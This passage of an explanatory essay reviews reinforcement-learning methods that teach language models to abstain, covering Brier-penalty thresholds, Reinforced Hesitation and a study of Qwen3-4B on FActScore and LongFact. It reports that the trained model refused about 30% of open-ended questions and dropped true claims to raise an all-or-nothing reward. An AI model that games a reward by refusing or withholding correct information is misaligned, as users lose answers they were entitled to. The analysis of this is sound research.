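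Bunched confidence scores matter most to someone who needs a strict threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a Brier-penalty model on MATH and let it answer only when its stated confidence reached the break-even probability. Raising that threshold from 67% to 83% increased abstentions only from 13.2% to 13.3%, but raising it to 91% increased them to 54.7%. About 41% of the responses must have had a stated confidence between 83% and 91%, and the stricter threshold withheld them all, although about 92% of them were right. The Reinforced Hesitation model trained with the penalty matching that 91% threshold got 62.9% of the problems right, compared with 42.7% for the Brier-penalty model at the same threshold, with nearly the same share of errors.

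### Questions without an answer key

The main objection to all these methods is that they need an answer key. No program can mark an essay or advice on a difficult decision right or wrong, and RLHF exists largely for such requests. The methods would help there only if the caution a model learned on short questions carried over to these longer responses.

The effect of this training carries over to some other short-answer questions, though both tests of this used questions with an answer key. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, trained on factual questions, made fewer errors on school mathematics (12.7%, down from 16.3%) and answered slightly more questions correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on one set of medical exam questions and saw the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on another.

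*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing open-ended answers. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. For long answers, a judge model split the text into claims and checked each one against a reference document. The answer earned a point only if the document supported every claim, with small deductions for garbled or uninformative text.

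After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the open-ended questions in the FActScore benchmark. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to caution learned on short questions. The trial can't establish that, because the model also trained on long answers. When they test the model, they count a refusal as a fully accurate long answer. If the training reward did the same, refusing would itself have earned a high reward.

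The answers it did give changed too:

| Benchmark | Claims per answer, before and after | Share of claims that were true, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% |

On FActScore this was a plain improvement, since the average number of true claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. On LongFact, where the model was already reliable, removing two false claims from each answer also removed about six true ones. The all-or-nothing reward encourages this. An answer with 20 claims, each 97% likely to be true, has only a 54% chance of being entirely right, so the model can raise its expected reward by leaving out good information.

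Even this method needs a reference document for each training question, and it checks only facts. It could detect an invented date in an essay but not a weak argument, and it cannot penalize bad advice that contains only true statements.
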